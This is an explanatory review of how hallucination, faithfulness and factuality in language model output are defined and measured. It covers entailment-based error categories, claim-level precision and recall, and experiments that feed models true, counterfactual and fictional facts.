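# How the meaning of truthfulness errors in language model output depends on the task

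## What veracity means and why the task matters

People use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it, for many tasks, such as translating, summarising, putting data into words and answering questions. In all of these tasks, whether the output is truthful depends on what a reader compares it with, and readers who make different but sensible comparisons can reach opposite judgments about the same sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London and is asked where he lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this an error because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general-knowledge questions might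 accept it because it is true.

In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, Van Deemter (2024) uses the wording of the courtroom oath to define veracity as whether a text tells the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. He ranks veracity above fluency and clarity because readers take a well-written falsehood more seriously than a clumsy one.

Each part of the oath can fail separately. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, use a news passage which reports that the FDA, the US drugs regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an initial outbreak in 2014. Suppose the task is to restate that sentence in full. A version that gives the year of approval as 2021 does not tell the truth. A version that stops after "2019" tells the truth but not the whole of it, because the outbreak has gone. And a version that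 repeats everything and then adds that a second vaccine followed a year later goes beyond the truth as the passage gives it, even if a second vaccine did follow. (The version with 2021 in it has also lost the correct year, so a strict counter might record two errors where most readers see one. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, mentions this among the complications: the number of errors in a text can depend on how one analyses it.)

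A text can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Van Deemter gives the example of a weather forecast that does not mention a hurricane. Listeners infer that none is coming, and if one arrives, the forecast has misinformed them. Another of his examples, taken from the logic of lying, is a man who boasts of his permanent job at a company without mentioning that the company is nearly bankrupt. Reiter would count any statement that leads the reader to a false belief as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. That seems right for someone who has to rely on the text, but it makes the verdict depend on the reader, and readers differ. Reiter himself lists calling a tourist attraction "close" when it is 10 km away as a borderline case. He also objects to a simple yes-or-no judgment, because some errors do far more damage than others, and a system that makes more errors may still be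 better if they are mild.

### Source, claim and entailment

The source is the data or text that the model is given to express, condense or rely on. In summarisation it is the document. In data-to-text generation, which turns structured data into prose, it is the data, such as a table of temperatures. Ji and colleagues add that in dialogue it is the conversation so far, sometimes with background sentences, and that work on question answering mostly treats world knowledge as the source. But the model does not receive world knowledge along with the question, so it is clearer to say that a question asked on its own has no source.

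A claim is a single statement in the output that someone can check on its own. Liu and colleagues imagine a model answering that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for his novels about alienation. The claim about the prize is false (Jon Fosse won it), but the claim that Murakami writes such novels is true. The evaluator has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to preserve hedges when they split the output, since "this is likely true" and "this is true" are different claims.

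Most of the definitions rely on the logical relation of entailment. A entails B if B must be true whenever A is true. For example, "approved in 2019" entails "approved before 2020", but not the other way round. The output has added nothing if the source entails it, and has lost nothing if it entails the source. Van Deemter builds a full set of logical categories from these two tests.

Faithfulness is agreement with the source, whether or not the source is true, and factuality is agreement with the real world. Taken literally, the Ebola passage dates the first outbreak to 2014, but the first known outbreaks were in 1976, so a summary that repeats the date is faithful but not factual. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries for testing error detectors, gives an example of the reverse, in which a passage states that water has a smell and a summary that says water is odourless is factual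 but unfaithful. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers detect hallucinations, allows for both mismatches and specifies a time for the world knowledge used in checking, because an answer that was correct last year may not be correct now. Ji and colleagues point out that some researchers instead treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes factuality the same as faithfulness.

A hallucination is content in the output that is not supported by the source or, when there is no source, by facts about the world. Ji and colleagues distinguish two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as "approved in 2021" does. An extrinsic hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by the source, such as a summary saying that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine when the passage mentions trials but not China. Extrinsic content may well be true and useful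 as background, but most researchers are wary of it because nobody can verify it from the source.

Ji and colleagues drew on earlier work that defined the two terms slightly differently. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call a hallucination intrinsic when the model builds it from material in the document, and extrinsic when the model ignores that material. One system they tested described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London. Maynez and colleagues count this error as intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and mayors of London. By the definition of Ji and colleagues it looks extrinsic, since the article neither supports nor contradicts the claim that Khan had been mayor. The shares of "intrinsic" errors reported in two papers may therefore measure different things.

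### How the word "hallucination" changed

In computer vision, "hallucination" was at first a positive term for software adding plausible detail to sharpen a blurred image. It came to mean a failure in text with machine translation. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used it for translations that were "completely untethered from the source material", and showed that many common designs of translation system were prone to them. In this sense, the term covers only gross failures, so a translation with one wrong word is poor but not a hallucination.

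Research on summarization set a lower threshold for hallucination. Maynez and colleagues say a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it, however short, lacks support in the source document, even if that part is true. One of their systems correctly added the year 2016 to a summary about the London mayoral race. Because the article never gives the year, they count the addition as a hallucination, though a "factual" one.

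As people began to ask models questions without supplying a document, they came to use the word for factual error in general. According to Liu and colleagues, in much current work it means fluent content that is wrong about the world, often with no statement of what standard the evaluator used. Some definitions include both senses. *HAD* (2025), which sorts hallucinations into 11 categories, defines them as output that seems credible but is either factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context provided. Other definitions have dropped the older sense. Under the grading instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), written for questions without a supplied document, extra correct details missing from the reference answer are not hallucinations, so the added "2016" would pass.

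In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to narrow "hallucination" again to mean only confident errors, so that an answer of "I don't know" would not count. They examined 91 papers from five major conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they asked, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own paper had done so. The sample is small, but the gap between what these researchers recommend and what they did is hard to explain by chance.

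None of these senses has replaced the others. Narayanan Venkit and co-authors (2024) examined 103 publications and found no agreement on the term. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, looked at 64 human evaluations of output from 2019 to 2024. Most compared the output with the input. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, and for 11 it was unclear what the judges had used. The mix of tasks, rather than a lack of concern about factual error, may explain why so few used outside knowledge, since 31 of the 64 evaluations were of summaries and only six were of question answering. Schmidtová and colleagues also suggest that the basis for judgment depends on the task. They found that comparison with the input is standard practice for summaries, translations and data-to-text, while standards varied the most for question answering.

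### Sorting tasks by what they do with their input

That pattern is roughly what one would expect if van Deemter is right. He proposes, in a short opinion piece and without an experiment, that the categories of error depend on the task and not on the architecture, the kind of system that wrote the text. Hand-written rules and a language model can make the same kinds of mistake when they turn the same readings into a weather report. But no single standard of veracity fits a model that writes both weather reports and essays. He sorts tasks by how much of their input the output has to express.

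Some tasks require the output to express all the information in the input. The typical case is data-to-text generation in which someone has already chosen the facts and the system only has to put them into words. A language model can do this too, once the facts are converted into a line of marked-up text, a step van Deemter considers almost trivial. In such tasks a missing fact is as much an error as an invented one, and both entailment tests apply unchanged. Van Deemter writes that his logical analysis holds in full if and only if the task is of this kind.

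Summaries and image captions should select faithfully from their source. Van Deemter keeps the requirement that the source entail the output, but the output only has to preserve the source's most important content, and logic does not determine which content that is. Not everyone accepts even the first requirement. Maynez and colleagues report no consensus on whether a summary may include true facts from outside the document, and they accept such additions if they make the summary better. People can therefore agree that a task is summarisation and still disagree about what counts as an error, so someone has to specify whether background knowledge is allowed.

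Unrestricted question answering and essay writing have no input, in van Deemter's sense, for the output to express. A question is a request, and its answer doesn't restate it. If all the data that shaped the model's response counted as input, every possible answer would pass the test of following from the input, because van Deemter notes that such data tends to contradict itself, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. He replaces the two entailment tests by asking whether the output is true in the real world and whether it is informative enough for its purpose. An evaluator can still check without a source whether the output contradicts itself. The replacement questions are harder, and van Deemter calls it "optimistic to say the least" to think that they always have objective answers. For example, it is unclear who decides what is objectively true in a political essay,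 or how much such an essay ought to tell its reader.

Van Deemter is tentative about several borderline tasks. The strict standard, on which the output must express everything, "may" apply to some kinds of table-to-text generation and some kinds of question answering, and it "might" apply to machine translation. He does not say which kinds, but there are reasons for caution. A table often holds far more than one sentence about it should report. In question answering, much depends on whether a supplied passage is the authority or only an aid, and the Sherlock Holmes example leaves that open. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which van Deemter co-authored, says that the move towards open-ended questions requires researchers to rethink how they define hallucination, because the answers often rest on world knowledge and not on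 well-specified data.

Van Deemter says that translation depends on an equivalence between input and output, which seems to make it the easiest of the three tasks to classify. But according to Ji and colleagues, most translation researchers agree on the word "hallucination" only when the translation is completely disconnected from the original. By that usage, a translation that omits one clause is not a hallucination, even though it breaks the equivalence.

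## A restaurant described from a list of facts

The strict standard requires the output to express everything in its input. It is easiest to apply when the input is a few facts that someone has already chosen. In Van Deemter's example, the input gives three facts about x: it is a restaurant, its food is Italian and its price is low. The output "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" expresses all three and adds nothing, as long as "affordable" means the same as "low price".

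He then looks at four outputs with errors. "x is an Italian restaurant" leaves out the price. "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" keeps all three facts but adds that the restaurant is vegetarian. "x is a veggie restaurant" makes the same addition and leaves out the cuisine and the price. "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" gets the cuisine wrong.

These mistakes could do different kinds of harm. Someone with little money might pass over the Italian restaurant because the price is missing. A vegetarian might book a table because of the invented detail and find little to eat, and anyone who wants Norwegian food will be disappointed. Van Deemter objects that each earlier classification groups some of these mistakes together.

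### Three older schemes

*Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) defines two kinds of error by entailment. An output contains a hallucination if it does not follow from the input, and an omission if the input does not follow from it. One output can have both.

Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, with no category for omission. In their example of a moderately priced hotel, calling the price high is an intrinsic hallucination, and placing the hotel in San Diego, which the input does not mention, is an extrinsic one.

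*A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) sorts errors mostly by whether the wrong expression is a number, a name or some other word. It also has categories for phrases that mislead because of their context, statements that nobody can check and any other errors. It has no category for omission either.

Van Deemter classifies the four outputs as follows, with a dash where he finds no category that applies.

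| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an Italian restaurant" | omission | – | – |
| "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | hallucination | extrinsic | incorrect word |
| "a veggie restaurant" | hallucination and omission | extrinsic | incorrect word |
| "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | hallucination and omission | intrinsic | – |

Dušek and Kasner's definitions classify the "veggie" and "Norwegian" outputs the same way, although the input leaves open whether the restaurant is vegetarian and rules out that it is Norwegian. (It rules this out only if a restaurant can have just one cuisine. Van Deemter does not state this assumption, but without it "Norwegian" would be an addition like "veggie".) Ji and colleagues' definitions distinguish those two outputs but classify both "veggie" outputs the same way, although one preserves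 every fact in the input and the other preserves only one.

The last column is open to dispute. Van Deemter notes that "veggie" might instead be uncheckable and "Norwegian" a wrong name. "Norwegian" should probably count as some kind of error in any case, since Thomson and Reiter's "incorrect word" covers any wrong word that is not a number or a name. A more basic problem is that they ask annotators to mark what is false in the real world, whether or not it is in the data. If the restaurant is in fact vegetarian, they would not count "veggie" as an error.

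### Deriving the categories from entailment

Van Deemter's remedy is to ask separately whether the input entails the output and whether the output entails the input, and to treat each combination of answers as a distinct case. If each entails the other, they are well matched. If only the input entails the output, the output is too weak, as when it omits the price. If only the output entails the input, the output is too strong. The sentence about the affordable veggie Italian restaurant is too strong because it entails all three facts and also something that the input doesn't entail.

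When neither the input nor the output entails the other, he asks whether the input entails that the output is false. If so, the output contradicts the input, as with the Norwegian restaurant. If not, they are logically independent, as with the veggie restaurant. This gives five categories, and each of the four faulty outputs falls into a different one.

This further question is not needed anywhere else, as long as the input and output are each consistent. If the input entailed both the output and the output's falsehood, the input would contradict itself. If the output entailed the input, and the input entailed that the output was false, the output would entail its own falsehood and so contradict itself.

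Some real outputs, however, are tautologies or contradict themselves. "x is Italian or not" is a tautology because it is true whatever the restaurant is like. In classical logic a tautology follows from everything, so this one follows from the input and counts as too weak. "x is a veggie steak restaurant" contradicts itself and therefore entails everything, including that the restaurant is Italian and cheap, so it counts as too strong. It would be odd to group it with a good description that has one detail too many, so van Deemter gives both the tautologies and the self-contradictions a subtype of their own.

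The same questions work for numbers. Suppose the input for a weather report gives only that the temperature is above 22 °C, and consider four outputs:

- "Above 21 degrees" is too weak. It must be true if the input is, but at 21.5 degrees it would be true and the input false.
- "Above 23 degrees" is too strong. It guarantees the input, but the input leaves open a temperature of 22.5.
- "Below 25 degrees" is independent. At 24 degrees both are true, at 30 only the input is, and at 10 only the output is.
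- "Below 22 degrees" contradicts the input, because no temperature makes both true.

"Above 21 degrees" is a looser version of the fact, with no word or attribute missing, so "too weak" describes the error better than "omission". Van Deemter admits that with numerical input it can be difficult to isolate the part of the output that is at fault. He expects that Thomson and Reiter would count all four as incorrect numbers. That seems doubtful for "above 21", because their annotators mark only what is false, and "above 21" is true whenever the input is true.

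### What the categories leave out

The categories show whether the output has added or lost information, but not how much. If the input gives a temperature between 20 and 30 degrees and the output gives one between 25 and 35, the two are independent, even though half of each range overlaps with the other. "x is a Norwegian restaurant" is in the same category as "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant", although it also omits the price. The categories also don't depend on what a text is about. "The cat is on the mat" is logically independent of the three facts about the restaurant, so it is in the same category as "x is a veggie restaurant".

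Van Deemter thinks these limitations are acceptable once people know about them. That is fair for a single short sentence but less so for a longer text. If the input has 20 facts, and the output expresses 19 of them and invents one harmless detail, the output is logically independent of the input, like the sentence about the cat.

Another difficulty is that we can't decide whether one text entails another until we settle what both mean. People in Helsinki and Singapore might disagree about whether "above 22 degrees" entails "it's a warm day", because "warm" is vague. Descriptions of price can be vague too. Dušek and Kasner found that their automatic test rejected "cheap" for a restaurant whose price range was "less than £20", and "adult-only" for one that was not family-friendly. They list both as faults of the test, but it was arguably right to reject "adult-only", because a restaurant can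 be unsuitable for children and still let them in.

Van Deemter gives "wall-to-wall sunshine", in a forecast for a sunny day, as an example of a metaphor. The data do not mention walls, so a literal-minded evaluator would call the phrase an independent addition, but any ordinary reader would accept it. He also wants evaluators to consider implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without stating it. For example, "x is an Italian restaurant but affordable" is true under the same conditions as the correct output. However, the word "but" suggests that Italian restaurants are usually expensive, which nothing in the input supports.

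Van Deemter says his analysis covers only the topic-independent part of a full analysis. Someone evaluating treatment advice for doctors, for example, also has to decide whether an error matters medically, and logic alone can't determine that.

### Probable inferences and sales talk

When van Deemter wrote the paper, he and his colleagues were running a pilot study in which domain experts applied the categories to commercial advertisements. He gives no results, but he reports that two kinds of addition caused trouble.

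Some advertisements contained information that the input did not state but that a reader could infer from it with high probability. Thomson and Reiter give the example of data on a basketball game that show the Memphis Grizzlies played at home but do not name the place. The team almost certainly played in Memphis, but teams occasionally play "home" games elsewhere, so the input does not entail "in Memphis". An evaluator who goes strictly by the data has to count the phrase as an error every time. Thomson and Reiter count it as an error only when the game took place somewhere else, which they believe is closer to what users want.

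For the restaurant, the strict verdict seems better, because the task was to express the given facts and no others. Whoever sets the task can also settle the matter in advance. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the prompt tells the model to express every fact and not to "infer, assume, embellish, or generalize" beyond them. Under that instruction even a nearly certain inference is an error. (A pedant could add that "affordable" already generalises beyond "low price".)

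The other kind of addition is sales talk, such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere". Van Deemter's team encouraged annotators to overlook it, reasoning that a customer would have trouble proving in court that it was false. The example in van Deemter's preprint, "a family-friendly atmosphere", fits this reasoning less well. Some collections of restaurant data record whether a restaurant is family-friendly, so an advertisement's claim to be family-friendly could be false.

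He acknowledges that this approach goes beyond his categories, because it involves checking whether the output is true, or likely to be true, in the real world, rather than whether it follows from the input. His annotators were not quite using that test either. An evaluator who tolerates both "in Memphis" and "amazing atmosphere" needs a separate reason for each. The first is probably true and would be easy to disprove if it were false, while the second is hard to disprove because it hardly states a fact.

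Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had to make a similar decision at trivago, a hotel search company, where a language model writes short "highlights" from hotel descriptions and reviews. They did not count phrases such as "a local gem" as errors, even when nothing in the description supported them. To judge how serious the other errors were, they took 60 stretches of text that annotators had marked as wrong and estimated whether a client would complain. They found no real error in 32. Clients were unlikely to complain about 13 and might complain about another 13. Only two were likely to lead to a demand for compensation or seriously damage the company's reputation. The likelihood of a complaint, like that of a lawsuit, is a reasonable measure of risk to a business but a poorer measure of truthfulness, since customers do not complain about falsehoods they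 never discover.

### Checking claim by claim

An evaluator can recover much of what the categories leave out by splitting the output into claims and checking each one. Two fractions then describe the result:

- Precision is the number of claims in the output that the input supports, divided by the number of all claims in the output.
- Recall is the number of input facts that the output expresses, divided by the number of all input facts.

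An addition lowers precision and an omission lowers recall. Evaluators often combine precision and recall in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

The output "x is a veggie Italian restaurant" omits the price and adds one claim that the input doesn't support. It claims that x is a restaurant, that it is Italian and that it is vegetarian. The input supports two of these three claims, so precision is 2/3. The output expresses two of the input's three facts, so recall is also 2/3. As whole texts, the input and output neither entail nor contradict each other, so an evaluator that compares whole texts puts this nearly correct description in the same category as the sentence about the cat on the mat, even though that sentence has a precision of 0/1 and a recall of 0/3.

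| Output | Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an affordable Italian restaurant" | well matched | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| "an Italian restaurant" | too weak | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | too strong | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| "a veggie Italian restaurant" | independent | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| "a veggie restaurant" | independent | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| "The cat is on the mat" | independent | 0/1 | 0/3 |
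| "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | contradictory | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| "a Norwegian restaurant" | contradictory | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The fractions distinguish all three independent outputs and also reflect the missing price in one of the Norwegian descriptions. But the descriptions of the veggie Italian restaurant and the affordable Norwegian one get the same scores, although only one of them contradicts the input. Precision and recall therefore cannot replace van Deemter's distinction between independence and contradiction.

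Evaluators can keep that distinction by labelling the claims before counting them. *XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) labels each fact in the data as correct, incorrect or omitted, and labels anything in the text with no counterpart in the data as extra. Precision is correct / (correct + incorrect + extra), and recall is correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted). In the paper's example, the data contain five facts about Marie Curie. The text gets three right, gives her birthplace as Krakow instead of Warsaw, omits the year of her death, and adds that she moved to Paris and that Pierre Curie was her husband. Precision is therefore 3/6 and recall is 3/5.

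In these formulas, one incorrect fact lowers the score as much as one omission plus one addition, because both denominators grow by one either way. The score is therefore the same whether an evaluator counts "Norwegian" as one error or two. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues nevertheless have a rule for deciding. They divide a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, and call it incorrect if one of these is wrong and omitted if two or more are. For example, if the data give Paris as the capital of France and the text has "Berlin is the capital of Germany", the fact about Paris is omitted.

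Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024), in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, define an omission as an error one repairs by adding something to the output, and an addition as an error one repairs by removing something. Their annotators marked omissions in the input and additions in the output. In 450 texts from 15 systems, they found 289 omissions and 306 additions, but the balance differed between systems. GPT-3.5, an early chat model, had 26 additions and 13 omissions. The annotators also found 27 repetitions, which one cannot detect with either of van Deemter's questions because repeating a fact does not change what a text entails. Only one person annotated each text, so it is unknown how far a second annotator would have agreed.

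Precision and recall also depend on what "supports" means. If it means "entails", and there is one fact and one claim, they reduce to van Deemter's two questions. "Above 21 degrees" then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0, and "above 23 degrees" has the reverse. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the input supports a claim only if it contains one with the same meaning. All four temperature outputs then score zero on both measures, so the measures no longer distinguish them. Matching claims one to one also misses what follows from several facts together. Marie Curie's birth and death years imply that she died at 66 or 67, but neither year alone does.

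He and colleagues distinguish "full" tasks, in which the output must contain all the input claims and no others, from "partial" ones, in which it may leave some out. The restaurant description is a small full task. Theirs were much larger, averaging between 12 and 51 claims, and no model they tested produced a perfect output more than 30% of the time. They describe this as models hallucinating in over 70% of outputs. That is misleading, because they score full tasks by F1, which also falls when something is missing, so a biography that left out one fact in 50 would count as a hallucination. The models are also old now, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the best of those tested.

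### Why precision needs recall

For a task of this kind, precision on its own is a poor guide. "x is a restaurant" has perfect precision, and a model could earn a high score by never writing anything more. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, shows that this can change which model looks best. He used data from Formula 1 motor racing, from which he could derive a complete list of the checkable facts about a decision such as when to change tyres. Six models then explained such decisions in three languages. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but expressed only 46% of the listed facts and came last on the F1 score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.84, and came first. (In English, Grok's recall was 0.84 and it was Grok that came first, so the result does not show that one model is always terse.)

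The missing facts were not necessarily errors, because Santillana's standard prompt asked for an explanation that used only the data, and a good explanation need not mention everything. He also tried a prompt that asked for every fact the data could support, and average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. The facts missing under that prompt were clearly errors of omission, because the task required a complete answer.

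Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) found a similar problem when they compared training datasets in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*. A model trained on restaurant descriptions made competitively few errors on some of the simpler kinds of data. Error counts alone would not have shown that its texts covered substantially less of the input than those of a model trained on a broader dataset.

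A model can also use a list of errors to correct its output. When Santillana returned contradicted claims and missing facts to GPT-5.4 mini for correction, precision in English rose from 0.64 to 0.88.

Precision is harder to measure than recall because the input fixes the number of facts, but the evaluator has to decide how many claims the output contains. If "Italian restaurant" counts as one claim instead of two, the precision of the "affordable veggie Italian restaurant" description drops from 3/4 to 2/3, while its recall stays the same. He et al. look for claims of intermediate size, because a whole sentence can mix supported and unsupported content, while the smallest fragments often lack the context a checker needs.

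Efimov-Zhang and colleagues met this difficulty with E2E, a widely used collection of short restaurant descriptions. They trained language models to find errors, and on examples where they had created the mismatches themselves, the best checker had an F1 score of about 98% for finding additions. On real outputs that people had labelled, the checkers scored about 75% for missing information but never more than 25% for added information. The low score may reflect the labels as much as the checkers, because people hardly agreed about what had been added. Their agreement was 0.104 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Phrases such as "with full service", which Dušek and Kasner found in the same kind of description, may be part of the reason, since one reader will take this for a new fact about the restaurant and another for decoration.

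## Sentences written from true, false and invented facts

The input for the restaurant was a short list of facts about one thing. Data about many things and the links between them often come as a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a triple of a subject, a predicate that names the relation, and an object, such as "Barack Obama | birth year | 1961". Wikidata is a public knowledge graph that anyone can edit.

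Researchers often give a model a few triples and ask for a sentence or two that expresses all of them and nothing else. As in the restaurant example, the output must match the input, even when the input is false. If the triple is "Lady Gaga | birth year | 1961", the correct output gives 1961 as her birth year. She was actually born in 1986, but a model that writes 1986 has made an error because its sentence contradicts the input.

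When a model is asked to write sentences from supplied facts, even hinting at doubt about them can be an error. In *Untangle the KNOT* (2024), a language model writes short passages from triples. The prompt tells it to accept any counterfactual information and to avoid words like "surprising" that would alert the reader to it. A model often cannot tell a false fact from a new one, so this instruction isn't necessarily meant to deceive. In *Task Matters* (2025), Sun, Bai and Dredze point out that users often supply information that has changed since the model's training. A model that "corrects" such information replaces it with an outdated fact.

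### Testing entailment in both directions

In 2020 Dušek and Kasner turned their definitions of hallucination and omission into an automatic test. It is now mostly of historical interest, since many researchers use an LLM judge instead, meaning a language model that grades the output of another. But the test is a very direct use of the two entailment questions. It relies on a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates how likely it is that one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The test runs as follows:

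1. A template turns each triple into a plain sentence. "Blue Spice | eat type | pub" becomes "Blue Spice is a pub."
2. To find omissions, the NLI model checks whether the output entails each of these sentences in turn. Any fact that fails counts as omitted.
3. To find hallucinations, the NLI model checks whether all the facts together entail the whole output. If they don't, the output counts as containing a hallucination.
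4. The verdict is "OK", "omission", "hallucination" or both kinds of error at once.

In one example, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the output is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The NLI model gave a probability of 0.97 that the output entails the location, but only 0.04 that it entails that Blue Spice is a pub. It gave a probability of 0.11 that the data entail the output, because the data don't mention children. The output was therefore correctly classified as having both an omission and a hallucination.

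However, part of the NLI model's verdict seems to rest on a mistake. The model gave a probability of 0.87 that the output *contradicts* the fact that Blue Spice is a pub, although many pubs admit children. Presumably it had learned to associate pubs with adults in training. The mistake didn't affect the result here because the test treats "neutral" and "contradicts" alike.

Dušek and Kasner tried the test on two collections. The first was WebNLG, where ten systems had written 2,230 texts from triples and crowdworkers had rated them. The test matched the crowdworkers' judgment of whether a text was correct for 77.5% of the texts. The second was the E2E restaurant data, with 13,230 outputs, where they compared the test with a hand-written script that searched for expected phrases. The test's results matched the script's on whether there was any error for 93.3% of outputs, and on which of the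 four verdicts applied for 91.1%.

They reread 100 of the WebNLG disagreements and found that the crowdworkers were right in 51 cases and the test in 42. If that share holds for all the disagreements, and the test and the crowdworkers were seldom wrong together, the test's true accuracy was nearer 87%. They traced 22 disagreements to noise in the ratings and another 22 to clumsy templates. For example, a template produced "One of the languages of Aenir is English language" about a book, and the NLI model failed to infer that the book "is written in English". In 14 cases the text was accurate but badly written, and the crowdworkers seem to have marked it down for that, although they were supposed to be rating meaning. This suggests that human labels, like the test, can be unreliable.

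Of 100 disagreements about the restaurants, 40 were over how to interpret a value, as with the "adult-only" restaurant. Another 33 came from gaps in the script, which did not recognise "for all the family" as meaning "family-friendly".

The test also depended on predictable wording. It agreed with expert labels on 97.8% of 400 outputs from variants of one system, but on only 70% of 200 descriptions written by people. Current models write more like people than like the systems of 2020, so agreement on their output would probably be closer to 70%.

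### Three versions of the same input

This test doesn't depend on whether the data are true. But the model that writes the text has learned a lot about the world, and that knowledge might help it with true data and hinder it with false data. To find out, Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, drew 70 sets of seven connected triples about people from Wikidata and made two altered copies of each. In the counterfactual copy, they randomly replaced names and values with others of the same kind, such as one person with another or one date with another. In the fictional copy, they used names that a language model had invented. They also sorted the dates to reduce cases where a person's death came before their birth, but one person born in 1975 still took part in a sporting event in 1970.

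ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5 at the time, then put all 210 sets into words. Each version had 490 triples. Axelsson and Skantze first asked crowdworkers to check each triple, but their agreement was barely above chance (0.016, where 1 is perfect), so the researchers checked the triples themselves.

| Input | Stated | Left out | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 2 | 17 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 |
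| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 |

ChatGPT expressed about 96% of the triples correctly whether they were true, false or invented. When it failed, it tended to misstate real facts and leave out invented ones. If its memory had been overriding false data, one would expect the counterfactual texts to contain the most contradictions, but they contained fewer than the factual texts. The counts are small, so this is weak evidence. ChatGPT also added information in 12 of the 70 factual texts, 10 of the counterfactual ones and 9 of the fictional ones, often an unfounded statement that the person "was survived by" a relative.

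The 2024 shared task of GEM, a research initiative on evaluating generated text, used the same three versions on a larger scale. In a shared task, several teams run their systems on the same inputs. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports the English and Spanish results. Crowdworkers gave each text up to seven points for containing *all* the information in the input, and separately for containing *only* that information.

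Five of the six English systems with complete results used a language model for at least part of the task. When the input changed from factual to counterfactual, their average score for adding nothing fell by 0.45 points, and their score for omitting nothing fell by 0.20. The sixth system, RDFpyrealb, consists entirely of hand-written rules, and its scores fell by only 0.08 and 0.03. Those rules don't draw on outside facts, so if the crowdworkers had simply marked down strange statements, RDFpyrealb should have lost about as much as the others. The systems with language models therefore probably did handle false data somewhat worse. They may have been relying on remembered facts, but an unlikely combination of names may also just be harder to put into words.

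Sedoc and colleagues gave the same instructions to four LLM judges. In the judges' ratings, the five systems lost only 0.15 points for additions, a third of what they lost in the crowdworkers' ratings. This may be partly because the judges gave nearly everything close to full marks, which left little room for a difference.

### Nine models and little-known facts

In September 2026, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues repeated the experiment with current models in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. Because the models might have seen existing test data in training, they started from questions that Czech and Slovak speakers had written about local matters. They converted the answers into triples and made counterfactual and fictional versions, which gave 2,847 inputs of one to nine triples each: 1,023 factual, 912 counterfactual and 912 fictional.

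Nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with 1.7 billion to 122 billion parameters, expressed every input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language related to Czech that about 25,000 people in Germany speak. This produced 102,492 texts, too many to check by hand, so another language model, Kimi K3, scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. Kimi was instructed to treat every triple as true, however absurd, so a text with an impossible time span such as "from 2000 to 1900" would get full marks if the triples contained it.

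False inputs barely lowered the scores, although Kochelka and colleagues had expected them to cause problems. On the 912 inputs that existed in all three versions, the mean score was 4.49 for factual inputs, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. Before rounding, the gap between factual and counterfactual inputs was 0.049 points, about one percent of the scale. The choice of language mattered far more, with an average of 4.87 in English and 3.46 in Upper Sorbian.

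One possible explanation is that a model can restore only a fact that it knows, and these facts were obscure on purpose. When Kochelka and colleagues asked the models to sort the inputs into factual, counterfactual and fictional, the best got 54% right and the small ones did little better than guessing. However, the two largest models scored 4.94 on inputs that they themselves took to be factual and 4.92 on those they took to be counterfactual, so suspecting that an input was false did not make them much less faithful to it. (A model can suspect that a date is wrong without knowing the right one, so this doesn't rule the explanation out.)

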